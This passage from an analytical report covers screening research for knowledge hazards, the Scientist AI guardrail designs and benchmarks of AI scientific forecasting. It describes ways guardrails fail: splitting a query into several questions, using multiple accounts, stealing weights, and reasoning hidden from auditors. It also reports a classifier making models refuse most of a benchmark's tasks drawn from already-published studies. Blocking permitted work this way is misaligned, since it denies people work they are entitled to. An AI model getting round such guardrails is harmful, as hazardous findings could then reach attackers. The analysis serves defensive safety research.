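| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed |
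| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

The early exit in Part I is a simple version of the stopping rule, and it lets most projects skip detailed prediction. But it depends on the researchers noticing the hazard, and they usually want the project to go ahead. The written answers are also riskier to keep than the scores, since they may contain much of what an attacker wants.

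Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same bin. For a harm of 10,000, the expected harm is 1 at the lower probability and 100 at the higher, so a threshold of 20 would allow the first experiment and block the second. They recommend more direct calculations for unlikely but grave outcomes. Averaging causes a similar problem, since several mild scores can hide a severe one.

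### Who could have foreseen the hazard?

Lewis and colleagues describe three cases in which scientists or officials recognised a possible hazard only after the research had produced a result.

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published work on mousepox that raised fears about smallpox, a related human disease. Another group from the same institution argued that the result could have been predicted and that nobody should have attempted the work. If so, specialists at the researchers' own institution could have warned them before they began. But the group made this argument after publication, and results often look more predictable in hindsight.

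Rating the class of experiment might have caught the mousepox hazard without a prediction, depending on how the experiment was described. Its purpose, controlling mice, sounds harmless. But what the team planned to do to the virus would have matched one of the types of experiment that a US committee listed as a concern three years later. Classifying an experiment by what the researchers will do is therefore safer than classifying it by its purpose.

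The hazard was even easier to foresee in the H5N1 case. In 2011, two laboratories reported work showing that this bird flu virus might be able to spread between people. The experiments were about transmission, so anyone who read the plans could have seen the possible hazard before the work started. The US government funded the research, but its biosecurity advisers considered the danger only after the researchers had submitted their papers. By then, one of the scientists had already presented his results at a conference. Lewis and colleagues add that a public argument over whether to release such work can draw attackers' attention to it.

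In the botulinum toxin case, by contrast, the people who first judged the hazard overestimated it, even with the finding in front of them. In 2013, researchers identified what seemed to be a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, with the journal's agreement. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had also limited who could check those findings.

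### What class ratings cost

Rating experiments by broad class blocks harmless work. Suppose one of the hundred experiments in a class would cause 5,000 units of harm and the rest none. The average is 50 units per experiment, so a rule that blocks any class averaging more than 20 would block all hundred, including the 99 safe ones.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The paused projects could still be dangerous, since an experiment could make a treatable disease harder to treat. But the restricted class seems to include work that few advocates of tighter rules had in mind. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch,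 who has long supported stricter oversight, said that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

Narrower classes would release more of the harmless projects, but they have fewer precedents. If none of 200 similar experiments ended badly, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, but if none of four did, it could still be as high as 53%. A screener with only four precedents will be tempted to supplement them with its own view of the science. The narrowest possible class contains only the experiment under review, so its "base rate" is a prediction of the result. Looking up a very close precedent may also reveal most of the answer.

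Neither a broad nor a narrow class accounts for a result that nobody thought to list. The screener can add a class for "anything else" and use past records to estimate how often experiments produce such results, but not how harmful the next one will be. Lewis and colleagues recommend treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. Applied without limit, this advice would stop all research, since almost any experiment could produce a surprise.

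### Revising the rating as results arrive

A natural reply to these objections is that the first rating can be revised, so it only has to be good enough to decide whether the next stage can go ahead. The 2024 US policy cited unanticipated results as a reason to evaluate research throughout its life. Under the 2026 policy, researchers who find that their work may meet the definition of banned research must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. At RAND, researchers repeat both parts of the assessment at the end of a project to catch hazards they did not expect.

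*SciTrace* applies the same idea to AI research agents. It tracks cumulative risk across four stages: forming an idea, running the experiment, writing the paper and reviewing it. At each stage, a model assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest assigned so far, so a warning about an idea still counts when the agent chooses its tools. The overall level rises another step if certain types of risk occur together.

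Carrying warnings forward had a modest benefit. In tests with Qwen2.5-72B, adding it to an earlier set of separate checks raised the rejection rate from 87.0% to 89.5%. A second component examines whole sequences of tool calls, since steps that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. With both components, the rejection rate reached 93.0%. But the benchmark contained only risky tasks, so the tests could not show how much harmless research the system would stop.

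*SciTrace* keeps the highest level assigned so far, so its rating can rise during a project but never fall. This protects against an agent gradually explaining away a warning. But it also prevents reassuring evidence from correcting a false alarm, and the botulinum case needed that correction.

Staged review is also less useful when a dangerous result arrives all at once. The researchers can stop work, but they already have the finding, and reporting it in any detail tells more people. Funders can reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to learn coarse facts first. In a search through a million candidates, for example, a laboratory might be able to test large groups before testing any candidate alone. If a group containing half the candidates gave a dangerous result, the screener could revise its rating while the laboratory still lacked about 19 of the 20 bits needed to identify the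 one responsible.

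## Estimating harm with the system's own world model

When class ratings can't settle a case, the screener has to predict what the experiment would find. A Scientist AI would make such predictions anyway, because it needs them to choose which experiments to propose.

### How a Scientist AI would choose an experiment

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats research as a cycle. The system starts with observed data, gives a probability to each theory that might explain them, and proposes experiments that should help tell the theories apart. Humans run or simulate those experiments and add the results to the data for the next cycle.

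There are far too many possible experiments to check one by one. The paper therefore proposes training an *experiment generator*, a neural network that suggests experiments and suggests the informative ones more often. An experiment is informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. Calculating this exactly would mean going through many combinations of theory and result for each candidate, so another network, the *information gain estimator*, learns to estimate it from a description of the experiment alone. The world model supplies the training examples:

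1. The current version of the generator suggests an experiment.
2. The system draws a theory that is relevant to the experiment, with probable theories coming up more often.
3. The system supposes that this theory is correct and that someone has run the experiment, and draws a result.
4. The system divides the probability of that result under the chosen theory by its overall probability across all theories. The logarithm of this ratio is the number that the estimator learns to predict.

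Averaged over many draws, these logarithms equal the mutual information between the theory and the result.

In the earlier example of eight additives, the system might be considering two theories. The *pointed* theory, with a probability of 0.3, gives additive 3 a 90% chance of being the one that works and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other seven. The *flat* theory, with a probability of 0.7, gives all eight the same chance. The overall probability that additive 3 works is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.3575. If the system draws the pointed theory and then additive 3, the estimator's target is log2(0.9/0.3575) = 1.33 bits. The average target over all possible draws is 0.42 bits.

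The system first writes down a hypothetical result in step 3. Nobody has run the experiment or even asked about it, but the system now has a record that names an experiment, a theory and a result. Each result appears in proportion to the probability the system assigns it. In a file of 1,000 draws for this experiment, about 358 would name additive 3 and about 92 would name each of the others, so a thief could count the entries to find the result the system rates most likely. The estimator needs only the description of the experiment and the target number, so the system could delete each result as soon as it had calculated the ratio.

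Step 4 requires the overall probability of the result, which also determines how far the screener is ahead of an outsider. So the system can't work out how informative an experiment would be without working out how much of the finding it already possesses.

The preference for informative experiments steers the generator away from experiments whose results the system can already predict. If the system is 97% sure that a named method works, testing that method can yield at most 0.19 bits, so the generator will seldom suggest it. This saves the laboratory time, but a dangerous finding the system has already worked out will rarely come up for review as an experiment.

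An experiment can be informative even when the system already knows a lot about its result. Suppose the system is 65% sure of one of a million candidates and considers the rest equally likely. Its remaining uncertainty is almost 8 bits, so the search could still look very informative. But if the favourite is right, the system already has 19.3 of the 19.9 bits that an outsider lacks.

The same Scientist AI also acts as the guardrail on the generator, estimating the probability that a proposal violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the guardrail checks only the proposals that are about to reach a human, the system will already have drawn results for dangerous experiments while training the estimator. A class rating between steps 1 and 3 could remove the worst candidates before the system predicts anything about them.

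### The rating passes through the prediction

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied how a system could limit the risk of an action without knowing which theory of the world is correct. For an action a in a situation s, they suggest calculating the probability of harm under a theory τ as

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(s′)

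The sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow. P_τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability, according to the theory, that the action leads to s′, and P_harm(s′) is the probability that s′ involves harm. (The original formula also sums over a reward that the agent receives, which makes no difference here.)

For a knowledge hazard, the action is running the experiment and releasing the result, and each s′ is a world in which people know a particular result. The probabilities P_τ(s′ | s, a) are the theory's predictive distribution. P_harm serves as the harm function, but it gives the probability of harm instead of the amount. The system needs a probability for each result to calculate the sum, so its harm rating depends on its prediction.

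Suppose the probability of harm is 10% if people learn that additive 3 works and 0.1% if they learn that any other additive does. Under the pointed theory, the overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 9.0%. Under the flat theory, it is 0.125 × 10% + 0.875 × 0.1% = 1.3%. Weighting the two results by the probabilities of their theories gives an average of 3.6%.

That average is too low if the pointed theory is right. The 2024 paper compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss the danger. Always believing the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, but some members are much less credible than others. The paper's method therefore multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of the harm. Here the products are 2.7%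 for the pointed theory and 0.9% for the flat one, so the cautious estimate is 9.0%. With a threshold of 5%, the system would allow the experiment if it used the average and block it if it used the cautious estimate.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. The proof assumes the system gave the true theory some probability from the start, and it doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

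When the observations depend on one another, the system has to take the highest estimate from a set of credible theories. This set can be very large. If the system initially gave the true theory a probability of one in a million, 99% confidence in the guarantee requires considering theories with as little as a hundred-millionth of the combined probability of those ranked above them. A set that large will probably include some theory that predicts harm from almost anything.

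For knowledge hazards, this kind of caution has a drawback, because searching for the most alarming credible theory generally means finding the one that most strongly predicts the dangerous result. In the example, the search picks out the theory that names additive 3. A record of the search would include that name, even though the 9.0% estimate doesn't.

The researchers tested their guardrails on a simple game in which an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with unknown average payoffs. The game "exploded" if a payoff exceeded a set limit. Because the payoff itself determined whether harm occurred, a guardrail could rate an option only by predicting its payoff.

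Over 10,000 games, the guardrail that averaged across theories prevented explosions when the threshold was strict. At looser thresholds it often failed, and it generally earned less than a guardrail given the true theory. Cautious guardrails that considered a large set of theories allowed few explosions, but they blocked nearly every action and so earned little. Even the guardrail with the true theory did badly at a threshold of 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each together carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

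The approach also needs data from which the system can learn what counts as harm, and the 2024 paper leaves collecting such data to future work. The game supplied the data automatically, but they will probably be scarce for knowledge hazards, since few dangerous findings have well-documented consequences.

### Deciding whether to release an answer

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines a guardrail for releasing an answer rather than for running an experiment. A separate program, the *Scaffold*, calls the Predictor and applies explicit, auditable rules to select what to release.

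Suppose a user asks how likely a statement is to be true, and the Predictor's answer is q. The Scaffold then asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H in two hypothetical cases. In one the system releases q, and in the other it withholds the answer. The Scaffold compares the two in *log-odds*, written logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold)

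Q is the Predictor's probability, and a negative Δ counts as zero. If Δ is at least a threshold α, the Scaffold outputs the symbol "noprediction" instead of q.

For example, suppose H has a probability of 0.004 if the system releases the answer and 0.001 if it doesn't. The log-odds are ln(0.004/0.996) = −5.52 and ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91, so Δ is 1.39. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so the user gets "noprediction". That threshold allows a release to multiply the odds of harm by up to 2.72, so with the same background risk the Scaffold could release an answer that raised the probability to about 0.27%.

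Comparing the probability of harm if the system releases a finding with the probability if it withholds it suits knowledge hazards because the difference measures only what the release adds. If everyone who might misuse the finding already has it, the two probabilities are almost equal and the system can answer. Convergence Analysis's test of counterfactual rarity serves the same purpose.

Log-odds are less suitable for deciding how much added risk to accept. An answer that raised the probability of a catastrophe from 40% to 60% would have a Δ of 0.81 and stay below a threshold of 1. An answer that raised it from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000 would have a Δ of 1.39 and exceed the threshold. An expected-harm rule would rate the first answer as worse because it adds far more risk. The paper sets a minimum probability to keep the logarithms finite, and a high enough minimum would make the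 smaller increase disappear. H is also a yes-or-no event, so designers who want stricter limits for worse harms would need to define several events, each with its own threshold.

The answer q is part of the harm estimate, so the system must have an answer before it can estimate the effect of releasing it. The Predictor never abstains, so whenever the system returns "noprediction" it is withholding an answer, and the user may learn something from the refusal.

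A safeguard in the 2025 paper could defeat this check if designers applied it to the harm estimate. To stop the system from influencing events through its answers, the paper suggests asking it to predict a world in which its output has no effect, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. Releasing a dangerous finding adds no harm in that world, so the harm estimate has to concern the real world, even though the answer may come from the hypothetical one.

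### What the safety argument leaves out

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user. If 1% of the Predictors at a given level of accuracy would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the authors expect dangerous Predictors to be rare.

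A dangerous finding may need only one mistaken release to cause harm. With the same illustrative figure, 1% of Predictors would make that mistake. The theorem's argument from rarity is therefore much less reassuring about knowledge hazards than about long campaigns of deception.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Misuse and honest mistakes are probably the most likely ways for a dangerous finding to do harm after leaving such a system. The guardrail is still meant to help, and the 2026 paper gives the risk of misuse as a reason not to release the Predictor's answers directly, but the theorem does not guarantee that the guardrail will work for this purpose.

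The theorem also measures safety by the *posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the system's starting assumptions and data. The posterior may fail to recognise a hazard, as the authors accept. If nothing in the data connects a finding with harm, the harm estimate will be about the same whether or not the system releases the answer. Δ will then be close to zero, so the system will release the answer, even if the Predictor has learned everything it could from its data. More computing power would not help, because it only brings the Predictor closer to the same posterior.

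Surprising results are another weak point. The guardrail in the 2025 paper may reject a question whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities that depend on such a premise are unreliable. But a screener has good reason to ask how much harm would follow if additive 7 worked, even if the system assigns that a very low probability, since an unexpected result can be the most dangerous one.

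The check also applies to one answer at a time. A user could identify the effective additive among eight with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.9, each would stay below a threshold of 1, but together they would raise the log-odds by 2.7, which multiplies the odds by about 15. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases and leave the details to future work. The Scaffold could consider a user's earlier questions, but this would create another sensitive record, and a user with several accounts might still evade the check.

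These limits will matter in practice because LawZero's announcement mentions discoveries in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, and LawZero has a Gates Foundation grant to develop AI that is safe by design and improves scientific research. In July 2026, LawZero announced that computing resources donated by Nvidia would support training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). Researchers therefore still have to measure how much of a hazardous finding a full-scale version would possess and how well it would judge the danger.

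### Where the finding remains

The guardrail controls only what leaves the system, not the computation that produces the answer, so a finding may remain in several places after the Scaffold has withheld it.

| Place | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| Results drawn to train the information gain estimator | Named results, in proportion to how likely the system thinks they are |
| The estimator's weights | Signs of which candidates the theories disagree about |
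| The Explainer's written reasoning | The steps that lead to the answer |
| The Predictor | The full predictive distribution, available to anyone who can query it directly |
| The Scaffold's records | Earlier questions and the answers it released or withheld |

The estimator outputs only a number of bits, but someone who stole it could still use it to narrow their search. They could have it score eight smaller experiments, each testing a single additive. In the example with the two theories, the test of additive 3 scores 0.42 bits and a test of any other additive scores 0.03. These scores show that the system's theories differ much more in their predictions about additive 3 than about the others. This doesn't prove that additive 3 works, but a thief would try it first.

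The *Explainer* helps the Predictor with difficult questions by proposing statements that might bear on the answer, like the steps of an argument. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The system can then return the statements with the answer as an explanation.

Like the justification for a verdict, these statements could be more useful to an attacker than the final probability. The designers want the reasoning in words so that people can audit it, because a deceptive system's goal would be harder to hide in reasoning that others can read. But readable reasoning also makes a leak more damaging. If the Scaffold withholds an answer, it should withhold the explanation too, but then somebody has to decide which auditors may read it. LawZero describes the design as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.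 The estimator can reject a dangerous idea only after the generator has produced it.

The Predictor may possess a finding before anyone asks about it. It trains on records that someone made a claim, and the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. If a paper in the data claims that a method works, the Predictor practises estimating whether it does. The 2026 paper also requires training to give substantial weight to the guardrail's harm questions, including those about any answer whose release could change the probability of H. This should make the guardrail more accurate, but a record of the training could show an attacker which questions have dangerous answers.

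Withholding q from one user doesn't remove it from the Predictor. Someone who obtained the weights could run the Predictor without the Scaffold and ask the question directly.

An auditor who inspects the Explainer's written reasoning could also miss a finding. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor's hidden layers, the internal stages of the network's calculation, may contain deductions that never appear in words. The system may therefore possess a result even if the auditor finds no trace of it in the Explainer's output.

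### Reducing possession or hiding it

One possible change is to train a network that takes a description of an experiment and outputs only a harm score. This is compatible with the 2024 paper, where the harm probability can be any function of the theory, the action and the data, and summing over results is only one way to calculate it. The world model could generate the training examples, as it does for the information gain estimator, and the system could then delete the sampled results.

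A score-only network would not output predicted results, but a reader could still infer them from its scores. Suppose it assigns a 3.6% probability of harm to a test of additive 3 alone, and a failed test would do no harm. A reader who knows that a successful test has a 10% chance of causing harm can divide 3.6% by 10% and learn that the network gives additive 3 a 36% chance of working. So the scores would have to be rounded to a few levels or kept from outsiders.

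This design reduces what the system possesses if the harm network runs on its own and somebody deletes the Predictor or keeps it elsewhere under guard. A thief would then get only the knowledge that affects the score, and little about which harmless additive works or why. If the Predictor stays on the same machine, the system still possesses the rest of the knowledge, and the score merely hides it. A separate network may also rate unfamiliar experiments inaccurately, because it can no longer use the world model to work out their consequences.

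The system could instead answer only whether the probability of harm lies below a fixed bound. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a statement is either true or false given the data and starting assumptions, even when the harm itself is uncertain. They suggest comparing the Predictor's estimate with the bound and leaving a margin for error. With a bound of 0.2% and a possible error of 0.05 percentage points, the system would say "below" only if its estimate was under 0.15%.

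A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but the Predictor still calculates the harm probability to produce it. Limiting the output to yes or no therefore usually hides possession without reducing it. The bound must also stay fixed, because a user who could choose it freely could find the estimate to within about 0.1 percentage points by asking ten questions that each halve the range.

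The exception is when the system can establish the bound without a detailed prediction. If even the worst possible result would carry only a 0.1% chance of harm, the probability must be below 0.2% whichever result is true. The system can then answer from the severity of the broad classes alone, as a class rating does. In this case the question does reduce the need for possession, because the system can answer without predicting the result.

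The 2025 paper also proposes using a second instance of the Scientist AI to judge whether revealing the first instance's answer would cause harm, without altering the answer. This may catch some errors, but it doesn't reduce possession, because the second instance has to receive the answer. The finding then passes through two computations and perhaps two sets of records. If both instances have the same weights and data, they will also tend to overlook the same hazards.

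A checker built on different data and methods would be better at catching mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that their protections overlap. For knowledge hazards, though, a checker good enough to judge the finding may become another possessor of it. An independent checker seems most worthwhile when it can work from a coarse description, such as the class of result and who would receive it.

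The most direct way to reduce possession is to build narrower systems. In *distillation*, a large model produces examples used to train a smaller one to imitate it. The 2025 paper suggests that a general Scientist AI could train narrow systems this way, which would inherit some of its ability to generalise but contain knowledge of only the relevant fields. A system distilled for battery research should then contain little knowledge of pathogens, so stealing it would give an attacker little help with them.

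A narrow system still possesses findings in its own field. It may also assess their danger poorly, since a battery model might predict a reaction accurately but lack information about who could misuse it or what countermeasures exist. The 2025 paper proposes using the general Scientist AI as a guardrail for narrow systems. This supplies the missing knowledge, but the general system has to keep running and receive the narrow system's outputs. The arrangement therefore reduces what the laboratory holds but not what the guardrail's operator holds.

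## How accurately AI systems foresee results and rate their danger

An AI screener that can predict few experimental results has little for a thief to steal, but it will also misjudge any experiment whose danger depends on the result. In 2026, several research groups measured how well current systems predict experimental results, and one measured how well they rate the danger of an existing answer.

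### Laboratory experiments

The newest measurement is *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each task describes a laboratory experiment and lists candidates, such as solvents or protein variants, which an AI agent must rank by their measured results. The agent has up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but it may not look up the study. The researchers built 100 public tasks from papers published since January 2025 and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments.

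A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Across the public tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 0.478. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 at medium effort and 0.409 at maximum effort, and the weakest of the thirteen configurations scored 0.227. In the median run, the agent ordered 64% of pairs of candidates correctly, compared with 50% by chance. An outsider lacks 1 bit of information about the order of each pair, and a screener that is right about 64% of pairs, and knows its accuracy, has about 0.06 of that bit.

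Memory can't explain all of this, because twelve of the thirteen configurations also beat random rankings on the unpublished experiments. But their success depended heavily on which property the laboratory had measured. In one series, it dissolved the same salt in different solvents. All thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked ten of these solutions by electrical conductivity. (A perfect ranking of ten would drop to 0.94 if first and second were swapped, third and fourth were swapped, and so on.) When they ranked eight of the solutions by the range of voltages each could withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07. A screener can therefore predict nearly all of one finding and none of another, even when both concern the same materials, so its average score is a poor guide to any particular case.

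The public tasks aren't a random sample of science. The researchers avoided simple trends, which are easy to predict, and near-ties, which are almost impossible to predict. They also chose most of the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from trial runs of GPT-6 Astra.

The agents made similar mistakes. Their rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). When candidates differed in temperature or concentration, the agents tended to assume that the result would rise or fall steadily with that variable. In a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, ten of the thirteen configurations ranked the results in temperature order and scored 0.222 or −0.222, while Opus 5.5 scored 0.978. A screening body that consults several AI models may therefore get much less independent advice than it expects, and the models will tend to overlook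 the same surprising results.

GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort but did not score higher. The agents also predicted their own scores poorly. In the 63 reports that gave an expected score, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49, and the two were almost unrelated across reports.

Opus 5.5 also refused 56 of the 100 public tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69, including every task in medicine. Anthropic's classifier for biological risk caused all the refusals, although the tasks came from studies already published in leading journals. The classifier seems to work like a very broad class rating, since it blocks questions based on their subject, before the model has predicted anything.

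### Machine-learning experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) mainly tested how well AI systems design machine learning experiments. The system under test proposes an experiment, a second AI system writes the code and runs it, and the first decides what to try next. The researchers recruited 24 experts to attempt the same eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching a comparable score in less than half the computing time.

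The researchers also tested prediction separately, on 1,173 experiments from 120 of these runs. A model predicted each experiment's score from its description and from the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive experiments in that run, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by one typical change.

Two simple rules served as baselines. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting that the next score would equal the best so far gave 0.561. Even an ideal forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this unavoidable error to be at least 0.211. The latest models have closed about half the gap between the first rule's error and that minimum,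 which implies an error of roughly 0.41.

Progress in prediction has been slow. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. By contrast, *TasteVal*'s measure of experimental design has doubled every three months since December 2025. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but AI systems' ability to find things out seems to be improving much faster than their ability to predict what they will find. Laboratories could therefore reach dangerous findings sooner while a screening body's foresight hardly improves.

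The forecasters in this test could see earlier results from the same project, as a screener can in a staged review. A screener that judges a proposal before work starts would have less information.

In one variant of the test, the researchers made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down, without being asked, numerical predictions before the results arrived. In a hazardous project, those notes would need as much protection as the hypothetical results that a Scientist AI draws in training.

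### Coarse and detailed foresight

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test on older models, compared several ways of asking for a prediction. It used 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, written from papers that appeared after March 2025. Fifteen models without web access answered between 14% and 26% correctly, while human experts in the relevant fields scored about 20%. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice, with three or four options, so guessing on those and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%.

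The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse when they had to describe the result in their own words, and worst when they had to give a number. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy even though the experiment was the same. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models recognise a correct outcome more easily than they produce one.

At first sight this helps screening, because a screener rating a class of outcomes only has to recognise which of a few broad results is likely, whereas an attacker usually needs exact conditions and quantities. If AI systems learn to predict broad results before details, there may be a period in which they can rate experiments usefully while holding little information that anyone could misuse.

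But the gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, while guessing a number almost never does. A less accurate forecast can also contain more information. Suppose two models are calibrated and spread their remaining probability evenly over the other answers. If the first picks the right one of four options 40% of the time, each forecast contains about 0.08 bits of information. If the second picks the right one of 100 equally likely ranges only 10% of the time, each forecast contains about 0.21 bits, more than twice as much. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second model possesses less of the finding.

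Multiple-choice questions also give the model part of the answer, because whoever writes the options has to include the finding among them. A model that could never propose a dangerous method might still pick it out of a list that an attacker supplies.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a wider gap of this kind. They turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions and tested six models on events after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when it was given a goal and had to choose which of four approaches had worked. It was right 49.1% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date. No model scored above 52.6% on those date questions, although always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach itself,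 its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done.

These results are close to the worst combination for screening. The models were no better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen, so they could not have supplied useful probabilities for an expected-harm calculation. But GPT-5.4 did well at choosing among approaches, which would help an attacker decide which to try from a short list. If it were calibrated, its 79.2% accuracy among four options would provide 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to identify the correct one.

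But that figure may be too high. GPT-5.4 did only about four percentage points better on advances from before its training cutoff, which it could have read about. It may often have eliminated the wrong options because they sounded less plausible, in which case the score reflects good scientific sense more than foresight.

In *SciPredict*, human experts were much better than models at judging which results they could predict without running the experiment. Both rated how predictable each result was. The experts answered about 5% of the questions correctly where they had given the lowest rating and about 80% where they had given the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, although they did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable.

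A screening body could use specialists' judgments of predictability to decide how closely to guard its records. If specialists say that a result is predictable, an AI screener probably knows more of that result than usual, and the body can guard its records more closely. The specialists don't have to write down a prediction, although some of them will have made one.

### What training changes

The tests so far have mostly used models as their developers released them. A screener would probably receive special training, and two studies found that training can make a large difference.

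*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 96,000 episodes built from real biological data on drug effects, gene function and genetic associations. In each episode, a model reads up to 16 earlier results and gives the probability that a related hypothesis is true. Half the hypotheses are true. The researchers scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

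Given one true and one false hypothesis picked at random, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, because their probabilities were generally too low.

A screener that underestimates the chance of a harmful result will be too lenient. Suppose a result would do 100 units of harm, and the screener blocks experiments with an expected harm above 20. If it gives the result a 15% chance, it calculates an expected harm of 15 and allows the experiment. But if such results in fact occur 30% of the time, the expected harm is 30 and the screener should have blocked the experiment.

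The benchmark may account for some of the underconfidence, since the researchers balanced true and false hypotheses, which were unbalanced in the original data. Predicting that most hypotheses will fail is therefore not unreasonable. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

Training helped with both. The researchers rewarded a much smaller model for accurate probabilities, and its best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. So a screening body could use harmless fields to train a screener to give calibrated probabilities, without teaching it anything about the hazardous field. The screener would still need another source of knowledge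 to pick out the dangerous experiments there.

Training can also turn a poor forecaster into a good one with modest resources. In 2025, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to judge which of two AI research ideas would perform better, deciding each winner by a vote across several benchmarks. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked which idea would win on one particular benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a small model that many laboratories could run. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Assuming both models are calibrated, its forecasts provide about six times as much information (0.22 bits each, against 0.04).

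Before training, the small model had done worse than chance, so it probably also had to learn how to answer the question properly. Even so, an evaluator who measures possession by testing a screener only as it stands will underestimate what a thief could get from it after some training on harmless, public results.

The version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its answers scored 71.35%, lower than the version that only answered, and the biology model of Igoe and colleagues also did slightly better without written reasoning. A screener may therefore be able to predict well without writing out reasoning that a thief could use or an auditor could check.

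### Rating the danger of a known answer

A screener that has correctly foreseen a finding still has to judge how much harm it would do. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, studied a related task, in which the answer already exists and an AI judge has to rate its danger. They assembled 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones in 12 disciplines, put them to 31 AI systems and scored each answer with a formula:

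S = H × R × (E + N)/8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. E (*executability*) is a rating from 1 to 4 of how completely the answer would let someone carry out the task. N (*net-new risk*) is a rating from 1 to 4 of how much the answer adds to what is already public. If a system answers a request of severity 4, and the answer has E = 3 and N = 1, the score is 4 × 1 × (3 + 1)/8 = 2.

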